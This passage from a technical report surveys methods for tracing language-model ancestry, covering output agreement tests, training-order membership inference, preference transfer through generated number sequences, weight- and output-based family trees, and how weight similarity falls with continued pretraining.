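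Biologists can use such trees because most organisms inherit their genes from their parents, but a language model can pick up a phrase from any text in its training data. A student distilled into random starting weights could learn its teacher's characteristic phrases and appear next to it in the tree. Two independent models could also be close together if their developers bought data from the same supplier or collected the same chatbot-written web pages. The blog post's analysis was meant to show which model another was "trained by or from", but a word profile can't distinguish the two.

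A real descendant can also lose its parent's word-frequency profile. *Antislop* presents software that finds the phrases a model overuses compared with human writers, then generates training data to teach the model not to overuse them. Word frequencies can suggest which models to compare and may support an accusation of distillation, but they are weak evidence for or against shared weights. A developer that kept records of its own training run can use tests based on the order of the training data to help distinguish descent from training on similar data.

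### System prompts, filters and routing

An API provider usually puts the user's request into a chat template, which marks where the message begins and ends, and may add a system prompt with instructions on how to respond. A base model given "Scholars carefully examined the fragile" might add "manuscript", while its chat version might ask what the user wants to know. The agreement test would record a mismatch even though the two models share nearly all their weights.

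Zhang and colleagues found that the agreement test had an AUC of 0.461, slightly worse than guessing, when the candidate parent was a base model that received plain text and most suspects used chat templates. When they sent plain text to every model, the test's AUC over all candidate parents was 0.988, higher than Stemma's 0.965. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, Stemma still found more related pairs, 90 percent compared with 82 percent for the best competing method.

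The prompts from Hu and colleagues also did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, finding only 7 percent of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 81 to 98 percent in the original study. Differences in prompt format may explain much of the drop, so an auditor should check a method on models known to be related, using the same format as the suspect's API.

Stemma was much less sensitive to what a provider adds. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the system prompts and sampling settings, asked models to play a role or reason step by step, and added retrieved documents to the prompts. Stemma found 93.5 percent of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Yang and colleagues also found that system prompts and retrieved documents had little effect on their scores, while fine-tuning and merging lowered them more.

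Filters can interfere by blocking a test prompt or replacing the answer. Stemma counts an answer without a recognizable option as a mismatch, so a filter that refuses many questions could hide a real relationship. Some providers might also rewrite prompts before the model receives them. Shao and colleagues simulated this with three small paraphrasing models, and ZeroPrint still gave related pairs scores of 0.875 to 0.913. Those scores alone don't show that the test still works, because paraphrasing might also raise the scores of unrelated pairs.

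Routing is harder to handle because the answers may come from several models. Suppose the provider in the example above sends half the prompts to another model that agrees with the candidate parent only 40 percent of the time. Overall agreement then falls from 62 to 51 percent. If the closest control stays at 48 percent, the p-value rises to about 0.09 and the test no longer detects the relationship.

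Companies that resell access to other developers' models can also substitute a cheaper one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent studies of model substitution and misleading model names in such services. An auditor therefore has to establish that one model produced all the answers before drawing conclusions about its ancestry.

### Choosing the controls

Poor controls can make ordinary similarity look exceptional. Two independent medical models, for example, may agree with each other far more often than with general-purpose controls, and the test would then wrongly indicate shared ancestry. When Nikolić and colleagues reduced the control set to four randomly chosen models, precision fell to 55 percent in the collection of larger, general-purpose models and below 10 percent in the more varied collection of small models.

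A test can also miss a real descendant if a control model descends from the candidate parent too, because the suspect may then agree with the control about as often as with the candidate. An auditor should therefore choose controls that have well-documented origins and match the candidate in tokenizer, language, subject and ability.

Such controls are hardest to find when the question is whether a company built its new model on its own previous one. The two models may share a tokenizer, post-training methods and much of their pretraining data, and no other company's model will match them in all three. The best control would be a model that the same company pretrained separately, but outsiders often don't know which of its models were.

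Stemma's main experiment provides some evidence on this problem, because three of its seven families come from separately pretrained Qwen models. Of the 672 unrelated pairs, 96 combine models from two different Qwen families. A false positive rate of 1 percent overall allows six errors. If all six were among those 96 pairs, their false positive rate would be about 6 percent, so a low overall rate doesn't guarantee a low rate for models from the same company.

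## Tests based on training order and shared initialization

Output tests can mistake two models trained on similar text for parent and descendant. Testers can instead look for traces of one particular training run with two other experiments. In the first, a tester checks whether a suspect model has memorized documents better the later they appeared in the candidate parent's training. In the second, a tester gives one model a preference, such as for owls, has it generate number sequences, and checks whether a second model trained on those sequences acquires the preference. This works best if both models have the same underlying weights.

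### Why the order of the data leaves a trace

Developers normally shuffle their training data, so a given document's position in training is random. Training on a document makes the model better at predicting it, but the model then partly forgets it as training on later documents changes the same weights. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) illustrates this with a text inserted into the training of OLMo-2 7B. The model's loss on the text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175 steps.

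A finished model should therefore predict documents from late in its training slightly better than those from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to test whether one model descends from another. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's weights, which retain a faint trace of the order of the parent's training data. An independent model may have been trained on the same documents, but in a different order.

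The 2023 paper that introduced the Pythia models seemed to rule out an effect of training order. It reported that the texts a model could reproduce word for word were no more common near the end of training than near the beginning. Potts, a co-author of the test, thinks this all-or-nothing measure hid the effect, because a model may assign a slightly higher probability to a late document without being able to reproduce it.

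### A worked example with five documents

The tester measures how probable the suspect model finds each document and compares the ranking with the parent's training order. In this invented example, a log-probability closer to zero means that the suspect predicts the document better:

| Document | Position in the parent's training | Suspect's log-probability per token | Rank, from worst to best predicted | Squared difference between position and rank |
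|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3.1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −2.9 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | −2.6 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | −2.8 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* documents without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

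Five documents can be arranged in 120 orders. If the suspect is independent of the parent's training run, the shuffle made each order equally likely, whatever probabilities the suspect assigns to the documents. Eight of the 120 orders would give a correlation of at least 0.8, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 0.07.

This calculation doesn't depend on the content of the documents. The suspect model may have trained on all five, and some may be much easier to predict than others, but neither fact makes one shuffled order more likely than another. The p-value is therefore exact even for two independent models trained on identical data. Zhu and colleagues' weight test is similar but relies on the random starting weights instead of the random data order.

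The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many documents. For large samples, multiplying the correlation by the square root of the number of documents gives an approximate z-score. A correlation of 0.01 across 10,000 documents gives a z-score of 1 and a p-value of 0.16, which is not statistically significant. Across a million documents, the same correlation gives a z-score of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

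Most of the variation in log-probabilities comes from the documents, since a standard legal notice is easier to predict than a poem. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this variation by subtracting the log-probabilities that an unrelated reference model assigns to the same texts, which cut the number of queries they needed about tenfold. The best reference models had trained on almost the same data in a different order.

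### Results from querying a model

The main experiment covered 41 public fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The researchers used 100,000 training excerpts of 64 tokens for each Pythia fine-tune and at least a million for each OLMo fine-tune. All but six of the p-values were at most 10⁻⁸. The three weakest results for Pythia came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. Their loss on the pretraining data was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base models.

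The trace also remained detectable after long continued pretraining, which can hide a model's descent from output comparisons. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested an OLMo 7B model for its original training order after another 544 billion tokens of training and got a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For OLMo-1.7, after another 2.3 trillion tokens, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴, but the test needed 256 million tokens of queries.

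The test also revealed a probable labelling error. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicate documents. Its probabilities showed no correlation with the order of that version (p = 0.91) but correlated clearly with the order of the original dataset (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

The test is easiest to run with an API that returns probabilities for a submitted text. But it also gave low p-values when the researchers roughly estimated those probabilities from a single generated response per query.

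### Results from generated text alone

Sometimes an investigator has only text, such as a suspected bot's posts, and can't query the model that produced it. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for this harder case.

The method that needs less compute counts how many eight-token sequences in the text also appear in each batch of the parent's training data. If the text came from the parent or a descendant, later batches should contain slightly more matches. For an unmodified Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, 640,000 tokens of text gave a median p-value of 0.30, and 19.2 million tokens gave 0.0003. Training the model for another 30 percent of its original number of steps raised the p-value for 19.2 million tokens to 0.04. The method needs far too much text to identify which model wrote a few posts.

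The other method needs much less text but requires training new models. The tester takes a copy of the parent saved shortly before the end of pretraining, reshuffles the remaining data and trains several alternative versions. If a text came from the parent, it should be more probable under the parent than under the alternatives. With toy models of 3 million parameters trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. The method stopped working once the suspect had been fine-tuned on 1 percent as many documents as the parent's training run used.

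To try this on larger models, the researchers used three existing versions of OLMo 2 trained on different shuffles of the same final 50 billion tokens. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-parameter one. But results varied widely, and a quarter of the trials with the larger model gave p-values above 0.06. The p-values are also approximate because each trial had only two other versions for comparison.

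### Who can run the training-order test

The test requires the parent's training data and the order in which it was used, so it suits the original developer or anyone investigating descendants of a fully open model such as Pythia or OLMo. In the Solar Open dispute, Zhipu could have run it if it had kept its training records, but Ko could not. Outsiders also can't use it to find out whether a company built a closed model on its own previous one, because only the company has the data.

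Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer that doesn't want to reveal all its data could disclose part of the training order, such as the relative positions of Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result. But a dishonest accuser could query the rival's model first and then invent an order to match its probabilities. A verifier would need proof that the accuser had recorded the order before the rival's model came out.

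Two models can also get a low p-value without sharing weights. The Pythia models of different sizes read the same data in the same order, and the test gave p-values below 10⁻²³ for all four sizes from 1.4 billion to 12 billion parameters. These models can't have started from the same weights, because their dimensions differ. If a company trained a new model from scratch on the same data in the same order as an older one, the test could therefore match the two. Distillation could in principle also produce a match, because text generated by the parent model carries a weak trace of the parent's training order.

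### Preferences that pass through numbers

A test based on shared initialization doesn't need the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than before, an effect they call subliminal learning.

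A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher that was not given the instruction, shows whether fine-tuning on numbers would have changed the answers anyway. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78 percent.

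Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting as copies of the same model in the original experiment. They proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves such a student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in more detail. Telling a model to love owls has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. That vector also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, in a way that depends on the model's weights. A student with the same weights can imitate the numbers by learning a similar vector, which also makes it love owls.

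The same vector would have different effects in a model with different weights. Blank and colleagues found that adding OLMo-3-7B's trait vectors to its own activity made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait. But with two post-trained versions of OLMo-3-7B, each version's vectors made it better at predicting the other's numbers.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

If preferences pass only between models with a common origin, the experiment could test whether two models share one. Cloud and colleagues generally found no reliable transfer between different models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal after training on numbers from the other.

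To support this result, Cloud and colleagues cite an interview with Michelle Pokrass, who led post-training research for GPT-4.1, as evidence that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o have the same initialization and that the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano do not share it. On the Latent Space podcast episode *GPT 4.1* (2025), published the day after the models' release, Pokrass said that OpenAI had newly pretrained nano and mini, while the larger version was "a new mid train". She did not say in the episode which older model the larger version was built on, but the number experiment points to GPT-4o.

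Mini and nano make good controls, because OpenAI pretrained them separately. Still, one correctly identified pair can't establish how often the test is wrong.

To run the test, an outsider has to get text from one model and fine-tune the other on it. If the candidate parent has open weights, the outsider can fine-tune it on numbers that the suspect generates through an API. If both models are closed, at least one provider must offer fine-tuning. OpenAI offered it for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but van der Weijden and colleagues report that the fine-tuning service used in the original work is no longer available. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the experiment on the pair for which it was most informative.

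### Transfer between independent models

Later experiments show that a common origin isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia and OLMo models for which they knew the starting weights and the training data. For each kind of pair they trained many students with different settings, and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. The table also gives the median increase in the probability of the chosen animal among those successful students:

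| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different dataset | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and dataset | 37% | 2.5 |
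| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was by far the strongest between copies of the same model. But it also occurred between models that shared only a similar tokenizer, and the largest increase for a Pythia pair with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. Among the OLMo models, sharing starting weights made almost no difference if the datasets differed. A positive result alone therefore doesn't prove ancestry.

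These pairs differ somewhat from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both models in each pair were fully pretrained from the same random starting weights, whereas GPT-4.1 apparently began from a model that OpenAI had already pretrained. Copies of a model saved at different points in one run are a closer comparison, and Tang, Anand and Paulo found strong transfer between late copies of the same Pythia model.

Transfer between independent models is even more common when the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities. Preferences then transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 pairs, the student learned more from the other model than from a teacher built on its own base model. Token probabilities usually make ancestry tests stronger, but here they make it harder to distinguish related models from independent ones.

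With ordinary text, the difference between related and unrelated pairs is usually clearer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found only weak transfer of preferences between different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a Qwen model could pass on letter counting, a skill it had learned through extra training. Training on that model's answers to unrelated instructions raised a Qwen student's accuracy by 16.8 percentage points but had almost no effect on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which scored 9.5 percent compared with 9.3 percent for its control. The strong mutual effect between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would be unusual for independent models, but a weak effect would be little evidence either way.

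The comparison is imperfect, because most of these experiments used far smaller models than OpenAI's.

### Why a negative result is weak evidence

The effect can also be absent between closely related models, or even between copies of the same model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Mistral's Ministral 8B, and Nief, Fu and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1 (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026).

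Small differences in the prompt can also affect the result. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50 percent of its answers. Without the prompt, it did so in about 13 percent, not far above the original model's 9 percent.

Whether a student model picks up its teacher's preference can depend on the method of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time when they used LoRA with the smallest possible matrices, and 3 percent of the time when they adjusted all the weights.

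Nief and colleagues concluded that LoRA causes the effect. Feng and colleagues dispute this because full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more data. Tang, Anand and Paulo also observed the effect with full fine-tuning, in a small Pythia model. Either way, outsiders have a practical problem, because a provider may not disclose which method its fine-tuning service uses.

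An auditor should therefore first check that the student can acquire a preference from a copy of itself under the same settings. If it can't, its failure to learn from the candidate parent is no evidence that the two are independent. The auditor should also test transfer in both directions, because Tang, Anand and Paulo found that some models pass on preferences well but acquire them poorly.

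## Reconstructing lineages: who descends from whom, and after how much training

A test on two models can show that they share weights, but a model may have dozens of relatives, and any of them, or none, could be its parent. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, lacked information about their ancestry. Researchers have therefore tried to draw family trees from the distances between models. Applying a law that counts training compute also requires knowing how much training each branch represents, which is much harder to find out.

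### From distances to a tree

Suppose a company pretrains model A and fine-tunes it in two separate runs, producing B and C. Someone else then fine-tunes B, producing D. Each fine-tuning moves the weights by 6 units. In a model with billions of weights, two unrelated movements are almost exactly at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the distances. B and C are √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 apart. Three movements separate C from D, so they are √(6² + 6² + 6²) ≈ 10.4 apart.

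| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| B | 6.0 | – | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| C | 6.0 | 8.5 | – | 10.4 |
| D | 8.5 | 6.0 | 10.4 | – |

An investigator who has only this table can link the closest models first, skipping any link that would close a loop. The result is a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every model. Here the links are A–B, A–C and B–D. These match the true relationships but don't yet show which model in each pair descends from the other.

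The margins can be much smaller in practice. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) lists the distances between ten fine-tunes of one model. The fine-tune labelled v1 is 6.34 units from the original weights, a change of only 0.4 percent of their overall size. Its nearest sibling is slightly farther away, at 6.52 units. If all ten had moved 6.34 units in unrelated directions, they would be about 9.0 units apart, but they are 6.5 to 7.8 apart, presumably because similar training moved them in similar directions. If those directions had been slightly more similar, some siblings would be closer to each other than to their parent, and the tree would wrongly connect them as parent and child.

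### Missing ancestors and merged models

Suppose the company never released A. The closest remaining relative of C is B, so the spanning tree links them as if one were a fine-tune of the other. Neighbour joining, an algorithm from biology, allows for missing ancestors. It repeatedly picks two models that are close to each other relative to their distances from all the rest and joins them under a hypothetical ancestor.

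This works well for living species, whose common ancestors are extinct. But the ancestors of language models are often still available, and neighbour joining places them at the tips of branches like every other model. Given all four models in the example, it would pair A with C and B with D, and the tree would not show that A is the parent of B and C.

A merged model causes a different error, because it has two parents and a tree allows only one. If someone averages the weights of B and C, the new model M lies 4.2 units from each of A, B and C. These are now the shortest distances in the collection, so the spanning tree links all three to M, and the newest model would look like their common ancestor. Horwitz and colleagues' method assumes a single parent, and they report only a preliminary experiment on finding both parents of a merged model.

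Similarity scores can also make unrelated models look related. Zeng et al. ran REEF, which compares models' internal activity, on ten independent models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama, Llama 2 and two versions of OpenLLaMA scored 93 to 95 percent with one another, so a tree based on REEF would have shown them as close relatives. With AWM, which compares attention weights, no pair among the ten scored above 1.5 percent.

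### Trees from weights

Horwitz and colleagues first group models into families by the distances between their weights, then build a tree within each family. In one family of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent–child links separating them.

The method was tested on collections of 105 image-recognition models. Each collection contained five separately pretrained models, four fine-tunes of each, and four fine-tunes of each fine-tune. A link counted as correct only if its direction was right. Accuracy was 94 percent when every fine-tune adjusted all the weights and 83 percent when some used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

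For collections that used only LoRA, the researchers replaced ordinary distance with rank, the number of independent directions in which two models' weights differ. Two siblings with LoRA matrices of rank 8 and 16 differ from their parent in at most 8 and 16 directions, but from each other in up to 24. Accuracy was 96 percent when the ranks were all the same and 100 percent when they varied. With ordinary distance, accuracy on the varied-rank collection fell to 78 percent.

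The method also recovered all but one of the documented links among versions 1.1 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It misidentified version 1.4 as a descendant of 1.3 instead of its sibling. In a larger tree with five generations and 121 models, its accuracy was 79 percent.

To get these results, the researchers had to tell the program how many families to look for and what kind of training each model had received. The models in a family also had the same architecture. None of the experiments included a language model that had been further trained on trillions of tokens, which can change the weights far more than a small fine-tune.

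### Trees from outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, build trees without access to the weights. They send each model 128 unfinished pieces of mathematical text, 32 times each, and record the first four characters of every answer. Comparing characters instead of tokens reduces the effect of different tokenizers. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of answers in which each model gives a particular continuation, the similarity of the two models is

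*S* = Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²)

where the sums run over all prompts and continuations. The distance is −log *S*, which is zero for models that answer identically. For a single prompt, suppose one model always continues with "sum", while another writes "sum" half the time and "product" otherwise. *S* is then 0.5 / √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71.

Yax and colleagues first chose five descendants of Mistral 7B, none of which was an ancestor of another. Neighbour joining recovered their documented tree exactly when the prompts were mathematics. With code prompts, it still got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place.

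The method was then applied to 111 open and 45 closed models. It grouped most of them by family, but some groups reflected shared training data. Meta's OPT, the Pythia models and one of the Falcon models appeared close together, although different organizations had pretrained them. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Three OpenAI models, including gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, appeared near a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen. Reading the tree as a record of descent would lead to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

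In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how strong the effect of shared data can be. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded each model's 20 top-ranked tokens two layers before the end of its calculation. The score for a pair of models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged over the prompts. Two lists that share 13 of their 20 tokens score 13/27, or 0.48.

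| Relationship | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tune and its base model | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

Models that shared data but no weights were more alike than fine-tunes and their base models. Part of this difference came from words that models tend to use often, whatever the prompt. After Wu and colleagues corrected for these words, the two highest averages were 0.35 and 0.33.

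The comparison also depends on which fine-tunes are in the sample. All three are DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's and Meta's models on R1's long reasoning texts. By contrast, Qwen2.5-32B and Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of it scored 0.81. A score that high is good evidence of shared weights, but a score of 0.4 or 0.5 could come from a heavily retrained descendant or an independent model trained on the same text.

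Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the base model of each of five R1 distillations from 33 candidates. The correct base was always among the top two but ranked first only once. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B scored slightly higher than the base version that DeepSeek had used. Some candidate always ranks first, even if the true base is missing. When the researchers removed the true base, another model from the same developer ranked first every time.

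### Several possible parents, or none

In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a method that returns a set of possible ancestors, which may be empty. The null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally distant from the suspect model. For each prompt, the method measures how much each candidate's answer differs from the suspect's. It then randomly reassigns these distances among the candidates 1,000 times to estimate how close the nearest candidate would be by chance.

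If the nearest real candidate is closer than in at least 95 percent of these shuffles, the program moves it into the set and tests the remaining candidates the same way. It stops when no candidate passes the test. If none passes in the first round, the set stays empty.

Testing the candidates together keeps errors from accumulating. If an investigator tested 50 unrelated models one at a time, with a 5 percent false positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false match would be 92 percent.

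Qiu and colleagues tried the method on 455 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set it returned contained both in 96 percent of cases and averaged 2.1 members. The two ancestors were typically a parent and a grandparent, and the set doesn't show which is which.

With enough prompts, the set is guaranteed to contain every true ancestor at least as often as the user specifies, for example 95 percent of the time. The guarantee covers only ancestors on the list of candidates, and it doesn't prevent the set from including unrelated models that happen to resemble the suspect. Some independent models are more alike than others, and those trained on similar text may stand out just as a parent would. Qiu and colleagues observed that a larger pool of candidates included more similar models from the same family, which sometimes entered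 the set or displaced the true parent.

They also suggest that a company accused of copying could use a high p-value in its defence. The p-value averaged more than 0.85 when the candidates included no ancestor of the suspect model and was close to zero when they included one. But a high p-value shows only that no candidate stood out, which would also happen if the accuser had left out the real parent or if long further training had made the suspect's answers too different from its parent's.

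### Which model came first

Most similarity scores are symmetric, so they can't show which model descends from which. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and the same is true of cosine similarity, correlations and the share of tokens that two lists have in common. In the four-model example, the links A–B, A–C and B–D would look the same if D were the original and B were fine-tuned from D, A from B, and C from A.

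The shape of the tree narrows the possibilities when one model has many close relatives. If each model has only one parent, at most one of those relatives can be that model's parent, and the rest must be its children. With only two models, the shape doesn't show which is the parent.

Horwitz and colleagues get the direction from a property of each model's weights that tends to rise or fall steadily during training. They use kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest:

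kurtosis = average of (*w* − *μ*)⁴ / (average of (*w* − *μ*)²)²

Here *w* is a weight and *μ* is the average weight. If four weights equal 1 and four equal −1, the kurtosis is 1. Changing one 1 to 3 and one −1 to −3 raises it to 21/9, or about 2.3. In the models the researchers examined, kurtosis rose during training on large, general datasets and fell during training on narrow tasks. They suggest that a model needs a wider variety of weights to represent general data.

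B should therefore have a lower kurtosis than A if it is an ordinary fine-tune of A, and a higher one if it came from continued pretraining. To work out which model came first, the investigator must already know which kind of training separates them, and that is often the point in dispute. Horwitz and colleagues assume this is known and leave inferring it from the weights to future work. For the Stable Diffusion models, they reversed the rule because each version had received more general training.

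Release dates are usually a simpler guide, as they were for Llama 2 and the leaked Miqu. They are less useful if both companies say they had an unreleased model earlier. Kuditipudi and colleagues' training-order test could then, in principle, show which model descends from the other, because only the descendant can carry a trace of the data added later.

### How similarity falls with further training

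A model B that descends from A could be a light fine-tune or the product of a second, very large training run. If the similarity between their weights fell at a predictable rate with further training, an outsider could use it to estimate how much training was added. Zeng et al. tested AWM and HuRef, an older weight fingerprint, on models that had been through 500 billion to 5.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining.

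They report each result as the number of standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs. The table converts AWM's results back into similarity scores, using Llama 2 fine-tunes for which the paper gives both figures.

| Original model | Descendant | Added tokens (trillions) | AWM similarity | HuRef (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | CodeGemma | 0.50 | 76% | 39.5 |
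| Gemma 2B | CodeGemma | 0.50 | 56% | 29.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Code Llama | 0.52 | 71% | 9.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Code Llama Python | 0.62 | 71% | 9.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llemma | 0.70 | 71% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen2-Math | 0.70 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | 1.00 | 50% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.50 | 38% | 0.6 |

Ordinary fine-tunes in the same study had AWM scores of 97 to 100 percent, so a score of 50 percent suggests that a model has changed much more than a typical fine-tune. But even the lowest score, 38 percent, is far above the 1.5 percent maximum for independent models, so AWM can still identify a model's ancestor after 5.5 trillion additional tokens.

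HuRef can't distinguish the three Qwen descendants from unrelated models, because their scores are within about one standard deviation of the average for unrelated models. The HuRef paper reported that a model's weights barely change direction during continued pretraining, but these results show that this doesn't hold for every long run. A low HuRef score is therefore poor evidence that a company pretrained a model from scratch.

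Similarity tends to fall with more training, but the scores can't be converted into token counts. The two Gemma models had the same number of added tokens but scored 76 and 56 percent. Qwen2-Math and Llemma also had equal numbers of added tokens, by Zeng et al.'s count, but scored 52 and 71 percent. Code Llama Python was trained on 100 billion more tokens than Code Llama, with no visible difference in score.

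Comparing added tokens with the original total doesn't help either. Llemma's additional training added 35 percent to Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens, while Qwen2.5-Math's added less than 6 percent to Qwen2.5's 18 trillion. Yet Qwen2.5-Math has moved much further from its parent. Differences in learning rate may partly explain this.

Measures designed for smaller changes have the same problem. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one model on increasing amounts of data, their most sensitive score fell no lower than 0.889. But the instruction-tuned versions that developers released scored from 0.823 for Qwen2.5-7B down to 0.208 for Qwen3-4B. The experiment shows the effect of more data under one set of training conditions, and developers use different ones.

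### Why distance doesn't give a token count

No published method appears to recover the number of additional training tokens from the distance between two models' weights, and there is good reason to doubt that one could work in general. The distance depends on the directions of the training steps as well as their number and length. Ten thousand steps of length 1 end 10,000 units from the start if they all point the same way, but typically only about 100 units away if their directions are random. Real training falls somewhere in between. A developer can also reach the same distance with fewer tokens by raising the learning rate.

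The rate of change also varies within a single training run. *Aquila2 Technical Report* (2024) found that the weights of two models, with 34 and 70 billion parameters, moved less per billion tokens as training continued. Outputs don't change at a constant rate either. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared saved copies of the Pythia models and found especially large differences between their predictions during the first 1,430 steps, while the learning rate was still rising.

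Merging can hide training. If two parallel runs, like those in Olmo 3's mid-training, move the weights equally far at right angles to each other, their average is only 71 percent as far from the starting point as either run, although the developer did twice as much training. Pruning, by contrast, can lower similarity without any training.

An investigator could estimate the amount of training better for a particular developer by measuring distances between saved copies from a run whose token counts and learning rates are public, such as those of the Allen Institute's Olmo models. The resulting curve would apply only to models trained with similar settings, though, and few companies publish what is needed to draw one.

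Weights that exactly match the original are sometimes a more direct clue to light fine-tuning. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, 81 percent of the embedding weights in v1 were bit-for-bit identical to the original. Trillions of tokens of ordinary training would be unlikely to leave so many weights untouched, so a high share of exact matches is evidence against long continued pretraining of those weights. A low share says little about how long a model was trained, because even after this light fine-tuning, only 6 or 7 percent of the weights in the layers that the paper examined were identical.

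### Three disclosed amounts of added training

For most models, then, outsiders have to rely on the developer's own figures. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published token counts both for an original model and for the continued pretraining that followed:

| Model | Original tokens (trillions) | Added tokens (trillions) | Added as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 14.8 | 0.84 | 6% |
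| Qwen2.5-Coder | 18 | 5.5 | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.5 | About 15 | 97% |

Moonshot has also given Kimi K2's total as 15 trillion tokens, which would raise the last figure to 100 percent. These shares also roughly estimate the added computation, because none of the three developers substantially changed how many parameters are active per token.

The term "continued pretraining" covers all three models, but K2.5's share is about 17 times DeepSeek-V3.1's. Measurements of added training might have to be quite precise. Qwen2.5-Coder's share is just below the EU's one-third threshold for companies that modify someone else's model, and a 9 percent error in the token count would be enough to put it above.

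### Solar Open 2

Upstage's Solar Open 2 is difficult to classify even though the company has described how it built the model. According to its model card, Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters, compared with about 102 billion in Solar Open 1. The change in architecture left most of the old weights unusable, so Upstage kept only the 2.3 percent that still fitted, set everything else to random numbers and pretrained the model on about 12 trillion tokens.

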